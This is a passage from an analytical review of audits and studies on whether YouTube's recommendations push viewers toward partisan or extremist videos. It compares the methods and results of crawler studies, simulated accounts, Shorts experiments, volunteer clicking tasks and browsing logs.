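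The choice of mainstream channels makes a bigger difference. Ribeiro and colleagues dropped some outlets that had posted more than 15,000 videos because they couldn't collect all the videos, and neither CNN nor Fox News is among their 16 most-viewed media channels. If those networks were missing from the collection, a recommendation from an alt-right video to Fox News would have counted as leading to "other". In Ledwich and Zaitsev's study, Fox News alone received more than half of the recommendations that other channels sent to the Partisan Right. Ribeiro and colleagues may therefore have missed much of the recommendation traffic to mainstream channels that Ledwich and Zaitsev measured.

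The labels affect which links count as a step towards extremism. The first study puts Joe Rogan in the intellectual dark web and Carl Benjamin's channel, Sargon of Akkad, in the alt-lite, so a link from Rogan to Benjamin counts as such a step. The second study puts both under "Anti-SJW", a tag for critics of "social justice warriors", so the same link stays within one group, as does a link from Fox News to the Trump supporter Candace Owens. Recommendations like the one from Rogan to Benjamin account for most of the movement towards extremism in the first study, and the second could not have detected them.

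Molyneux's label has the opposite effect. Ledwich and Zaitsev class him as White Identitarian. He had 193 million views, compared with about 274 million for the 16 most-viewed alt-right channels combined, so moving him into the first study's most extreme group would have made it much larger and possibly easier to reach. But the second study's three labellers agreed poorly on some of the harsher tags, including "Provocateur" and "Revolutionary". When a tag lacked a majority, the channel kept only its milder tags. Ledwich and Zaitsev acknowledge that the categories are partly subjective and published their data so that others could check them.

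The studies' dates probably matter little to their disagreement, though some of the alt-right channels in the first study had disappeared from YouTube by December. Both teams collected recommendations after YouTube began demoting borderline videos in January 2019, so neither can tell what Tufekci or Cain would have seen a few years earlier. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues criticise the first study, among others, for treating a changing system as static. Their own logged-out test in spring 2020 found that YouTube boosted established media but continued to recommend some misleading and controversial videos, which is roughly what we would expect from the video data in both 2019 studies.

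### The dispute over logged-out viewers

Neither team used accounts with a viewing history. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that personalisation "could reveal a completely different picture" and declined to make bold claims about the recommendations. Ledwich and Zaitsev were more confident, arguing that YouTube would have little reason to build a complex system and then apply very different criteria to people who log in. They cited a paper by YouTube's engineers in support, and added that recommendations on a personal account had stayed close to what its owner usually watched and had also led to mainstream channels.

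McCann, in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, replied that the purpose of a recommender is to suit the individual. The engineers' paper that Ledwich and Zaitsev cite states that the system uses a person's watch history, demographics and location. The system could apply the same criteria to everyone and still give very different lists to someone with no history and someone who has watched 200 alt-right videos. McCann thought Ledwich and Zaitsev's results were valuable as a description of what new viewers see, and rewrote their abstract to cover only those viewers.

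This objection seems right, and Ledwich and Zaitsev partly concede it in their limitations section. They write that they expect recommendations to become more finely tuned with each video watched, and that they could not collect data from individual accounts. Their conclusion is sound for a first-time visitor, but we can infer very little from it about heavy viewers like Cain.

The objection applies equally to the first study's reassuring finding that alt-right videos were almost absent from its video recommendations, since that finding also describes only what people with no history would see. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* lists the lack of personalisation as a limitation of both studies, and reports that YouTube did promote extreme content after an account had interacted with far-right videos.

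## Simulated accounts with a viewing history

A simulated account has a viewing history, which a logged-out crawler lacks. To build this history, software plays a chosen set of videos in a browser, and YouTube links that viewing to a signed-in account or to a cookie, a small file that identifies the browser. After this training, the software records the homepage, then opens a seed video and follows the recommendations beside it. If two accounts differ only in their training and get different recommendations, the difference comes from the training, apart from some random variation.

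Viewing history can change the recommendations beside a video by adding candidates related to videos the person watched earlier and by reordering the candidates that come from the current video.

*Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* reports an experiment in which bots each watched 20 videos from one popular children's channel. The researchers checked whether each recommended video was also on YouTube Kids, the company's separate service for children. The share of homepage videos that were not on YouTube Kids fell from 93.7% to 41.5%, and nearly all of the drop came within the first three videos watched. The homepages of bots that watched random videos showed no such change. Children's videos are an easy case because their audience is so distinct, but the result suggests that YouTube adapts quickly to what an account watches.

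### A hundred thousand accounts

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained more than 100,000 accounts. Each had one of five political leanings, from very left to very right, and watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos with that leaning. The accounts relied on cookies, because signing in would have required a verified phone number for each one.

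To score a video's slant, the researchers looked at the people who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many prominent left-wing figures (L) and right-wing figures (R) those people followed, and calculated

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the people who tweeted a video followed 30 left-wing figures and 10 right-wing ones, its slant would be (10 − 30) / 40, or −0.5. Videos below −0.6 counted as very left, those at or above +0.6 as very right, and those between −0.2 and +0.2 as centre.

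The accounts labeled "very right" were less extreme than that label suggests. Their training videos came from politicians, news outlets, pundits and journalists, and a 2022 preprint of the study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, labeled the same range of scores "right". The accounts resemble heavy viewers of partisan news more than followers of white nationalists.

Their homepages matched their training fairly closely. In the table, "own side" includes both the very partisan and the milder category.

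| Homepage recommendations | Very-left accounts | Very-right accounts |
|---|---|---|
| First place: own category | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First place: own side | 77% | 81.7% |
| First place: other side | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| First eight: own category | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| First eight: own side | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| First eight: other side | 23.0% | 14.3% |

For centre accounts, 44.4% of the videos in first place leaned right and 30.1% were centrist. Haroon and colleagues see this as a sign of right-wing bias in the algorithm. It could also mean that right-leaning political videos were more plentiful or more popular on YouTube at the time, a possibility the audit doesn't test. In a small extra experiment, just over thirty accounts watched a balanced mixture of very-left, centre and very-right videos, and their homepages still leaned heavily to the right.

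The researchers also trained some accounts only on MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel, and others only on Fox News. The top recommendation almost always shared the channel's politics, but only 23 of the 184 recommendations to the MSNBC accounts came from MSNBC, and 21 of the 176 to the Fox accounts came from Fox. YouTube mostly recommended other channels with a similar slant, as we would expect if it linked videos through shared viewing.

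In the test of the "Up next" recommendations beside the video, each account started from a seed video picked at random from all the training videos, so a very-right account might have started with a left-wing speech. The account then followed the recommendations for 20 hops. Among very-right accounts, the share of very-right videos was 1.7 times its starting level after one hop, but only about 1.4 times after twenty. Among very-left accounts, the share of very-left videos was 5% above its starting level after one hop and then stayed fairly stable.

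For very-right accounts, the largest rise came at the first hop, although Haroon and colleagues describe the result as an increase deeper in the trail. It looks more as if the account's history steered recommendations back towards its usual viewing after a random start. This is a content rabbit hole, and it is weaker evidence that the recommendations became steadily more partisan.

### Stable slant, more problematic channels

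Haroon and colleagues tested for escalation in two ways, and the results seem to conflict.

The average slant of videos barely changed over the 20 hops. It went from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones, and the researchers detected no such change for the other three groups. With this many accounts, even tiny shifts are statistically significant, and the researchers consider these too small to matter. They wrote in the preprint's abstract that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content", but in the published version they report no meaningful increase in extremity.

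This test was unlikely to detect a large change, because it covered only the videos in each account's own category. The average for very-right videos has to fall between +0.6 and +1, and the average for centre videos between −0.2 and +0.2. If a centre account had moved on to very-right videos, its average would have excluded them. In addition, the slant score describes a video's audience rather than its content. A conservative news clip and a white nationalist rant could both score +0.9 if the people who tweeted them followed the same Republican politicians.

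The other test used lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels, compiled largely from the two 2019 studies of political channels. These channels supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first hop and 2.5% at the tenth, after which their share declined. The decline may only reflect gaps in the lists. The earlier studies' full lists, which also included channels those studies considered harmless, covered 37.9% of the recommended channels at the first hop but only 21.6% by the twentieth, so more of the problematic channels probably went uncounted at later hops.

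Both results can be correct, because an average is a poor way to detect rare changes. If 1.3% of recommendations changed from a slant of +0.77 to the maximum of +1, the average would rise by only 0.003.

| Accounts | Recommendations from problematic channels | All recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very left | 17,374 | 1,650,151 | 1.05% |
| Left | 15,132 | 1,634,174 | 0.93% |
| Centre | 16,101 | 1,598,058 | 1.01% |
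| Right | 19,239 | 1,560,922 | 1.23% |
| Very right | 22,146 | 1,535,263 | 1.44% |

(Together these come to 1.1%, which is lower than the share at the first hop. The totals may include homepage recommendations.)

In total, 36.1% of accounts were recommended at least one video from a problematic channel, ranging from 32% of left and centre accounts to 40% of very-right ones. There were about 90,000 such recommendations, or 0.9 per account. They were concentrated in fewer accounts than chance would predict. The accounts that received any got about 2.5 each, whereas a random spread would have reached about 59% of accounts. This fits the earlier finding that extreme videos are hard to reach but well connected to one another.

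The doubling from 1.2% to 2.5% is not strong evidence of a radicalization pathway. Every trail began with a video from outside the problematic channels, so those channels' share had to start at zero. In the simple model of mainstream, borderline and extreme videos, the share of walkers on extreme videos also rose for several hops and then levelled off, even though the links never changed and no walker had a history.

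The gap between the groups is a better measure of the effect of viewing history, because all the accounts drew their seeds from the same pool. Very-right accounts got problematic recommendations about 1.4 times as often as centre accounts. Even this difference may reflect subject matter more than extremity, since most of the listed channels lean right. The lists also include the intellectual dark web, so one recommended interview by Joe Rogan was enough to count an account among the 36.1% that received problematic recommendations.

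The accounts always played whatever came next, which few people do. Later researchers gave bots real people's viewing histories to get closer to normal behaviour.

### Homepages of far-right viewers and young men

In *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, Joe Whittaker and three colleagues used a much stricter definition of extreme. A video counted as extreme only if it justified violence or portrayed a group as less than human. Videos that were radical or abusive but did neither counted as "fringe".

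Researchers set up three YouTube accounts in early 2019 and subscribed each one to ten far-right channels and ten apolitical ones. For a week they played no videos on any of the accounts. For the next week, they played seven far-right videos for every three neutral ones on one account, did the reverse on another, and still played nothing on the third. They recorded each homepage twice a day and rated 1,443 recommendations, of which 85 were extreme and 409 fringe.

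After the far-right account began watching videos, YouTube was twice as likely to show it extreme videos and 1.39 times as likely to show it fringe ones. YouTube was about a third as likely to show extreme videos to the other two accounts. It also placed extreme videos higher than moderate ones on the far-right account's homepage, at median positions of 5 and 10.

Whittaker and colleagues call this amplification, and it is good evidence that YouTube responds to far-right viewing by recommending more far-right videos. But the account had already subscribed to far-right channels, so YouTube may have just been showing it new videos from the subscriptions it used most. The study also used only one account for each viewing pattern and didn't test whether recommendations became more extreme with each hop.

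The same design found no significant effect on Reddit, but only 30 of the 2,100 Reddit posts were extreme, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. On Gab, a social network that hosts a lot of far-right material, they compared the "Popular" and "Controversial" timelines with the newest posts, rather than comparing accounts with contrasting histories. Neither timeline promoted extreme posts, though "Popular" favoured fringe posts over moderate ones. Technical problems at Gab limited the researchers to five visits. The results therefore suggest, at most, that YouTube differs from the other two sites.

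The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, simulated more ordinary viewers for *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026). Analysts created three accounts for fictional American men aged 29 or 30. One watched videos about cryptocurrency, one watched the video game Minecraft and one watched male stand-up comedians. Each account watched and liked at least 150 videos, then played them all three more times. Software then recorded each account's homepage every 15 minutes for two weeks.

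Between 49% and 68% of recommendations were about the account's interest or something close to it, and the gaming account had the highest share. (The report's summary gives 62% as the upper figure.) News and politics made up 3% to 8% and came from both left and right. ISD found no significant amount of extremist content and no rabbit hole. But in its earlier tests, YouTube had recommended misogynistic or otherwise harmful videos to accounts trained on right-wing videos in 2022 and to accounts posing as teenagers in 2024.

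The three interests in the 2026 test had no political slant, and the accounts clicked on nothing during the two weeks. The test shows that YouTube didn't push these accounts towards extremism unprompted. It can't show what would have happened if one of them had clicked on the first angry political video it was shown. The analysts used software to sort the videos by topic and checked 20 from each group, so they could have missed a few extreme videos in a large group about something else.

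An account's coded gender may affect its recommendations even when the account has no specific interest. The trade publication Tubefilter (2026) reports an experiment in which male-coded accounts received videos on a narrower range of political issues than female-coded accounts did, with more emphasis on confrontational questions of domestic order.

### How the settings change the answer

Some of the disagreement between audits comes from how researchers set up their accounts. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, changed one setting at a time and ran the matched accounts simultaneously. They compared the results with the variation between identical accounts, since YouTube can recommend different videos even when the settings are the same.

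In the first experiment, half of the accounts watched 32 fringe training videos about subjects like the flat earth, and the other half watched 32 popular videos about the same subjects. Each account then opened an obscure or popular seed video on an unrelated topic and followed recommendations for ten levels. The table shows how much changing the training videos or the seed video affected the average views of recommended videos, beyond normal variation.

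| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect on average views |
|---|---|---|
| Training videos | Popular seed | 0.84 million |
| Training videos | Obscure seed | 1.82 million |
| Seed video | Popular training | 1.51 million |
| Seed video | Fringe training | 2.87 million |

On average, one seed video had a larger effect than 32 training videos. Chandio and colleagues call this "recency bias". They used only one obscure seed and one popular seed, so the exact effect sizes could depend on those two videos. But Brown and colleagues, who worked with logged-in volunteers, also found that recommendations resembled the current video.

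This fits YouTube's description of what determines each list, and it would help explain why Haroon and colleagues' simulated accounts got such partisan homepages but less partisan recommendations beside videos. It also means that logged-out walks are a better guide to the "Up next" panel than one would expect from McCann's objection, though a poor guide to the homepage.

Depth also made a large difference. Recommendations beside the seed averaged 13.7 million views, compared with 6.0 million at the tenth level. Channel entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 4.59 to 3.12 bits, which is like going from 24 equally common channels to about nine. An audit that continues for ten hops would therefore find more obscure and repetitive recommendations than one that stops after the first. Neither trend shows that the videos became more extreme.

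Several other settings seemed not to matter. Signed-in accounts got much the same recommendations as browsers with cookies, and accounts that watched 10% of each training video got much the same as those that watched 25%. This supports the shortcuts that Haroon and colleagues took. But Chandio and colleagues used only four sets of recommendations for each setting, and could have missed a difference of a million views or more in some comparisons.

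Chandio and colleagues also discuss why Haroon and colleagues found a right-wing bias when Ibrahim and colleagues, in another audit published in 2023, found a left-wing one. The two teams differed in how they maintained their accounts, how much of each video they played and which seeds they chose. In Chandio and colleagues' experiments, the share of each video watched had no clear effect, but the choice of seeds did. Account maintenance mattered in one respect, since clearing an account's watch history after training changed both the popularity and the subjects of its recommendations. The choice of seeds, account maintenance or both could therefore explain the disagreement.

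### Short videos without a related list

YouTube Shorts has no panel of related videos. The viewer sees one video at a time and swipes for the next, so an audit can only record the sequence and vary how the simulated viewer reacts.

*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025) started from 4,542 Shorts about Taiwan's 2024 election, the territorial dispute in the South China Sea, or general subjects. Each session began in a fresh browser and continued for 50 recommendations. The software played every video for 3 seconds, 15 seconds, or up to a minute.

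In the sessions that began with politics, recommendations moved almost entirely away from the subject at the first step, however long the software watched. Entertainment soon dominated, and cheerful videos replaced angry ones. Views and likes also rose sharply at the first step. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, found similar drift by comparing still images from the videos. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) reports that Shorts recommendations favour high-engagement videos more strongly than recommendations for ordinary videos do.

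For a viewer with no history, one political Short has little influence on what comes next, whereas the current video strongly influences the "Up next" panel. This suggests that item-to-item similarity in the strict sense plays a small part in Shorts.

A viewer who watches every video for the same length of time reveals no preference. In *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) simulated a preference by having software watch on-topic videos for longer. A language model rated each title from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (highly relevant), and the software watched the video for 3, 15 or 60 seconds accordingly. In the comparison sessions, it watched every video for 3 seconds. The team added up the scores over 50 recommendations, and dividing by 50 gives a rough average per video.

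| Topic | 3 seconds for every video | Longer for on-topic videos |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| China in general | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| South China Sea dispute | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Selective watching doubled the feed's relevance to the topic for Russia and more than doubled it for China. Dagtas and colleagues describe this as a rapid narrowing, but an average relevance of 0.32 means that at most about a third of the videos were related to Russia. YouTube may also treat a three-second view as a sign that the viewer is not interested, in which case the comparison sessions gave negative feedback on the topic rather than no feedback.

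The narrow topics gained much less. The team suggests that the algorithm responds less well to interest in detailed subjects. A simpler explanation is that far fewer Shorts are about the South China Sea than about China, so a feed correctly matched to an interest in Chinese politics would still score poorly on the narrower topic.

Cosse's (2024) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Recommendation Systems of Short Video Platforms*, compared how a simulated viewer's reactions changed the feed, testing each reaction over 550 Shorts. Watching videos that matched the viewer's interests changed the feed most, followed by liking them. Sharing and disliking had very little effect. The feed also narrowed to fewer categories, especially when the viewer reacted consistently.

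For *Recommending Toxicity*, Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024) set up five phones for Shorts and five for TikTok. On each platform, four of the phones had accounts for fictional boys aged 16 or 18. The researchers used half of these phones to search for ordinary subjects such as football and gaming, and the other half to search for the "manosphere", a network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist groups. The fifth phone on each platform was a control, on which they did not engage with any particular content. By the last of eight rounds of 50 videos, 78% of recommendations on Shorts were toxic, compared with 76% on TikTok. This is the most alarming result for Shorts, and consistent reactions to the videos probably explain much of it.

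The researchers watched and liked every problematic video they were shown, including on the phones they had used to search for football. Between rounds, they also searched for new terms and liked the top five results. The 78% therefore shows how completely the feed can adapt to an eager viewer, but is little evidence of what a boy who swipes past such videos would see. "Toxic" was also a broad category that included videos about "alpha masculinity".

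The early part of the experiment is more worrying. On Shorts, manosphere videos appeared after 2 minutes of viewing on one of the two phones simulating users with ordinary interests, and after 17 minutes on the other. Baker and colleagues also describe the 2022 test by ISD and Reset Australia, in which Shorts adapted to viewers faster than ordinary YouTube and showed more extreme videos sooner.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which TikTok steered accounts towards right-leaning videos even after they had started with left-leaning ones. Recommendations based on similarity to the starting videos would have leaned left.

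In these audits, watch time appears to be the main cause of narrowing on Shorts, but it depends on a measure of similarity between videos. If someone watches a video about Russia to the end, that indicates they want more like it, and YouTube still needs a way to find other videos about Russia, or other videos that the same people watch. PLUM's Semantic IDs, which already supply candidates for Shorts, provide that kind of similarity.

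Similarity can also increase watch time. For *WatchLens* (2026), researchers built a video platform and divided its users into two groups. After each video, one group got a list of videos from the same category, while the other got a list spread evenly over five categories. The first group watched for longer in total and was more likely to continue to another video. If the same is true of Shorts, a system trained only to maximise viewing time would learn to recommend similar videos even if no engineer had designed it to.

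## Volunteers told which recommendation to click

In autumn 2020, Brown and colleagues recruited 1,639 YouTube users in the United States, had them log in to their own accounts, and told some of them exactly which recommendations to click. Real accounts have years of viewing history, while simulated ones have only the history that researchers give them. Assigning the clicks helped separate YouTube's suggestions from the users' own choices, which are mixed together in an ordinary log of what someone watched.

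### The clicking task

Each participant installed a browser plug-in that recorded recommendations, then opened a seed video that the researchers picked at random from a set of 24. One group clicked whichever recommendation interested them most. The other group followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation.

Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022) used the task to study videos about election fraud, and describe it in more detail in *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*. Fifteen of the seeds were political and nine were not, and the team updated the list every week. Participants went through 20 videos with about 20 recommendations beside each, so each person supplied roughly 400 recommendations. The plug-in showed the position of every video they clicked, so the team could check whether people had followed their assigned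 rule and drop those who hadn't. Participants skipped advertisements. They also skipped YouTube's films, because the recommendations beside a film are all for other films.

To get slant scores from Reddit posts, the team used correspondence analysis, a statistical method that places videos close together if users of the same forums liked them, much as a co-watch method links videos with the same viewers. The main axis of the resulting map runs from the political left to the political right. A language model trained on these positions scored all the other videos.

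In the team's tests, the model's scores correlated at 0.89 with the positions from Reddit and at 0.66 with people's own ratings of the videos. The scores are good enough for averages over hundreds of recommendations, but less reliable for a single video. Because the model uses only text, it could give similar scores to a speech and to a rebuttal that names the speaker in its title.

### Separating the recommender from the viewer

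A made-up example shows why the fixed rule is useful. Suppose YouTube ignores who is watching and recommends videos whose average slant, on the scale from −2 to +2, is half that of the current video. A conservative and a liberal both start from a centrist video (score 0). The conservative always picks a video 0.3 to the right of the list's average, and the liberal picks one 0.3 to the left.

The conservative's videos score +0.3, then +0.45, and eventually level off at +0.6, while the liberal's level off at −0.6. Their recommendations now average +0.3 and −0.3. These recommendations depend only on the last video each of them clicked, but they make it look as if YouTube has inferred their politics.

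If both of them always click the second recommendation instead, their politics no longer affect their clicks. Both stay near 0 on average, and the gap between their recommendations disappears. If a gap remained, it would have to come from something YouTube knew about their accounts.

Telling volunteers which recommendation to click can't remove the effects of their earlier choices. Their watch histories and subscriptions come from years of clicking, and this design attributes their influence to the recommender. During the session, clicking by position also gives YouTube misleading information about what a volunteer likes, so the test could understate how quickly YouTube adapts to a person who keeps choosing the same kind of video.

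### The influence of the current video

Brown and colleagues found that the slant of the current video strongly predicted the slant of the next recommendations, whether people chose freely or followed a rule. The influence of earlier videos faded quickly, and the two most recently watched mattered most.

The evidence is strongest at the first step. The researchers assigned seeds at random, so the people who started on a conservative video were, on average, like those who started on a liberal one. If their first recommendations differ in slant, the seed must be the cause. At later steps, YouTube has already recommended the current video to that person, so its slant could partly reflect their account. But the pattern also appears when people click by position, so personal taste is unlikely to explain it.

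This is the most direct evidence that real, logged-in viewers encounter content rabbit holes. It is consistent with the "recency bias" that Chandio and colleagues found in simulated accounts. It doesn't show which kind of similarity is responsible, because shared viewing and matching content would both produce the same result.

If only the last couple of videos have much influence on recommendations, a viewer who leaves a political rant for two or three cooking lessons should soon get mostly cooking beside the video. Such a short memory also makes the simple model of mainstream, borderline and extreme videos more realistic for a single session, because each hop in that model depends only on the current video.

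However, Bisbee and colleagues say that participants rarely stayed long on any video. YouTube may give less weight to a video that someone leaves after a few seconds, so watching three hour-long interviews could have a more lasting effect on recommendations than the same number of videos in this task.

### Two answers about echo chambers

In this research, a person is in an echo chamber when their recommendations cover a narrow range of views centred on their own. The team changed its mind about what causes echo chambers.

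In the 2022 preprint *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues concluded that YouTube's algorithm pushes people into mild echo chambers. All 527 participants followed a rule for which recommendation to click, so the team attributed the gap between liberals' and conservatives' recommendations to the algorithm. According to a Brookings article on the same analysis, the gap was statistically significant but very small, and the two groups' recommendations overlapped a great deal.

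The version published in 2026 attributes echo chambers mainly to viewers. When volunteers chose what to click, YouTube recommended somewhat more conservative videos to Republicans than to everyone else. The difference disappeared among those who followed a rule.

The free-choice group explains only part of the change, because the two versions also have different results for people who followed a rule. This is possibly because they compare different groups. The 2022 analysis separates liberals, moderates and conservatives, whereas the published version compares Republicans with everyone else. Combining moderates with liberals would shrink a gap that was already small. In both versions, people's politics made little difference to what YouTube recommended when they weren't choosing the videos.

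The recommender can still contribute to echo chambers. The conservative and the liberal in the example differ only in which videos they choose, but those choices change their recommendations only because YouTube keeps suggesting videos like the current one. If every list averaged 0 regardless of the current video, the conservative would still pick videos slightly to the right, but both people would keep getting the same recommendations. The published result is therefore consistent with a recommender that applies the same rule to everyone and still helps people sort themselves by politics.

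### Drifting right without escalating

The longer people continued, the further recommendations also moved towards moderately conservative videos, whatever the person's own politics, and the narrower their range became. In an interview for The Markup's *Investigating YouTube’s Ideological “Rabbit Hole”* (2022), Megan Brown said the drift was to about the level of the Wall Street Journal, which she did not consider particularly extreme. The Brookings article describes the drift as fairly small, though much larger than the gap between liberals and conservatives.

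Recommendations can drift and narrow without escalating. Suppose again that each video has half the slant of the one before, but now with 0.2 to the right added at every step. The table shows the average slant for people who follow a rule.

| Seed video | Seed's slant | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | −1.50 | −0.55 | −0.08 | +0.28 |
| Centrist | 0 | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.38 |
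| Very conservative | +1.50 | +0.95 | +0.68 | +0.47 |

All three trails head towards +0.4. The very conservative trail becomes more moderate, the very liberal one crosses the centre, and the centrist one moves a little to the right and levels off. On a radicalization pathway, scores would keep moving further from 0, and Brown and colleagues found no such pattern on average.

The table also suggests a different explanation for the narrowing. The Brookings article measures the spread of recommendations pooled across many participants. In the example, the pooled spread shrinks because trails from different seeds converge, even if each person's list stays as varied as at the start. The measured narrowing was also minimal, so it is weak evidence that individual viewers were losing variety.

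The cause of the drift is unclear. According to the Brookings article, YouTube's political videos may lean conservative overall, or the algorithm may favour conservative ones from a balanced collection. *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), a blog post on the published study, adds that conservative videos may attract more views, watch time or likes.

The scoring method might also contribute. The language model learned from videos posted in political forums, so it has little basis for scoring a guitar lesson. It might give most non-political videos about the same score, near the average for its training videos. If people's trails moved from politics into entertainment, their scores would then converge for reasons unrelated to political slant.

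Other audits don't settle the direction of the drift either. In *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) used simulated viewers of six political types, from far left to far right, and found that recommendations leaned left. The rightward drift is therefore less certain than the influence of the current video, which studies with both volunteers and simulated accounts support.

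### The 3% who reached an extreme

The 2022 analysis classed 14 people, about 3% of the total, as having gone down a rabbit hole. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 1.6% to 4.4%. The analysis counted the most liberal 5% and the most conservative 5% of recommendations as extreme, so one in ten qualifies however mild the whole collection is. Since recommendations tend to resemble the current video, we would expect a few trails to end up near one edge and stay there for a while by chance. Without an estimate of how often that would happen, we can't tell whether 14 is a large number.

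Brown told The Markup that these people were outliers but still a serious concern, because 81% of Americans use YouTube and 3% of them would be a very large number of people. That is a fair warning against relying on averages. But the 3% describes volunteers who clicked the same position up to 20 times in a row, so we can't simply apply it to people who choose what to watch and can stop. An ordinary viewer might abandon such a series of recommendations at the second video, or might seek it out and watch for much longer.

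### Election fraud and the limits of a left-right score

Bisbee and colleagues found a difference in personalised recommendations that a left-right score could easily miss. They used data from 361 people who did the task between 29 October and 8 December 2020, around the presidential election, and answered questions about whether the election was fair. All of them had been given a rule for which recommendation to click.

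The researchers expected sceptics to get more videos about election fraud, because people tend to prefer videos that agree with them. They write the value of a video to a viewer as

U = −(α − a)²

where α is the viewer's belief and a is the position of the video. The value is highest when the two match. A recommender that maximised it would keep sceptics supplied with sceptical videos, but would have no reason to offer anything more extreme than they already believed. Tufekci's account requires something else, such as a taste for stronger material than one's own views. Bisbee and colleagues accept that some people may have such a taste, though their model leaves it out.

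The researchers identified the relevant videos with software that groups videos by the words in their titles, descriptions and tags. The most sceptical participants got about eight more videos on election fraud than the least sceptical, out of roughly 410 recommendations each. Most of the extra videos either endorsed Donald Trump's false claims of fraud or reported them neutrally. The difference shrank but remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education, party and other characteristics. It also remained when they adjusted for watch history among the participants who had shared theirs.

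Eight videos in 410 is about 2%. If each scored +1 and replaced a video that scored 0, the person's average would rise by only 0.02 on a scale from −2 to +2. That change would probably be too small to show up in an analysis of average slant, even though eight suggestions about a stolen election could matter to someone who already suspects one. This could explain why the same task produced no partisan gap in slant among rule-followers but did produce one in videos about fraud.

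The researchers didn't account for subscriptions, so some of the extra videos may have come from channels that sceptics already followed and that began covering fraud after the election. They asked about beliefs after the clicking task, so the recommendations could in theory have influenced the answers, though the researchers found no sign of this. They labelled videos by hand in 2021, after YouTube had started removing videos that made false claims about the election, so they probably missed some of the most extreme ones.

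The scores are also a poor measure of extremity in general. When the team compared them with other researchers' channel labels, "right" and "far right" channels had similar distributions, so a trail from a conservative broadcaster to a white nationalist might show little change in slant. Haroon and colleagues found something like this with simulated accounts, whose recommendations barely changed in average slant while the share from problematic channels grew. Brown and colleagues' result is good evidence against a steady move to the far left or far right of the scale, but weaker evidence against a move towards conspiracy theories or hatred, which a left-right score doesn't measure.

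### One session in 2020

The team recruited its volunteers through Facebook advertisements, and they did not represent YouTube's users as a whole. The volunteers in the election study were mostly Democrats, and were younger and better educated than Americans in general. About a third of the participants in the 2022 analysis were Republicans, which is enough to compare the parties. But people who follow white nationalist channels are rare, and they may be less willing than others to let a university record their screens. If YouTube treats them differently, an average over 1,639 volunteers could easily fail to show it.

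The task also required a desktop or laptop browser, so it left out phones and the YouTube app. It took place more than a year after YouTube began demoting borderline videos, so it isn't evidence of what Tufekci saw in 2016 or what Cain saw before that. It doesn't cover PLUM either, which came later and considers roughly the last 100 videos a person watched. Previously watched videos may matter more in that system than they did in 2020.

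A single session is also too short to capture a process like Cain's, which took years. Each of his choices became part of the history that YouTube used for later recommendations, and the fixed rule interrupts that loop by design. Even the people who chose freely had only one session in which their clicks could affect what came next, and the researchers had assigned their starting point.

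## What recorded viewing shows about real users

Records of ordinary browsing cover months or years, and nobody assigns viewers a starting video or tells them what to click. But unlike the clicking task, these records don't separate YouTube's suggestions from the viewer's own choices.

### Who watched extremist channels

Chen and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020, for a median of 133 days. They recruited from an online survey panel and included extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed hostility towards women or racial minorities in 2018. They weighted the results to resemble the US adult population. A browser extension logged the pages participants visited and saved a copy of each YouTube video page, including the recommendations they didn't click. The time participants spent on alternative and extremist channels did not noticeably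 change after they installed the extension.

Based on the team's channel lists, 15.4% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6.1% watched at least one from an extremist channel, compared with 43.5% for mainstream media. Extremist channels accounted for only 0.51% of all video views. About 0.6% of participants, the equivalent of seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, so a few more heavy viewers in the sample could have changed the totals a lot.

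Most of these viewers had already subscribed to similar channels. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of extremist views. Among those who watched any extremist video, subscribers averaged 14.6 minutes a week, compared with about two and a half seconds for everyone else.

Hostility to women, as measured in the 2018 survey, predicted this viewing well. For an otherwise typical person, the team's model predicts 0.08 minutes of extremist videos a week at the lowest hostility score and 51 minutes at the highest, though the plausible range for the second figure is 7 to 353 minutes. The survey took place before the recorded viewing, but some participants may already have watched extremist videos by then. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier recommendations may have introduced some people to such videos and made them more resentful.

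### From a recommendation to a more extreme channel

Participants followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel in 0.07% of video visits, or about one in 1,400. The table shows the share of visits that met each condition of Chen and colleagues' rabbit-hole test, alongside the shares of participants given earlier. The last row covers only extremist channels.

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
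|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Moved to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |
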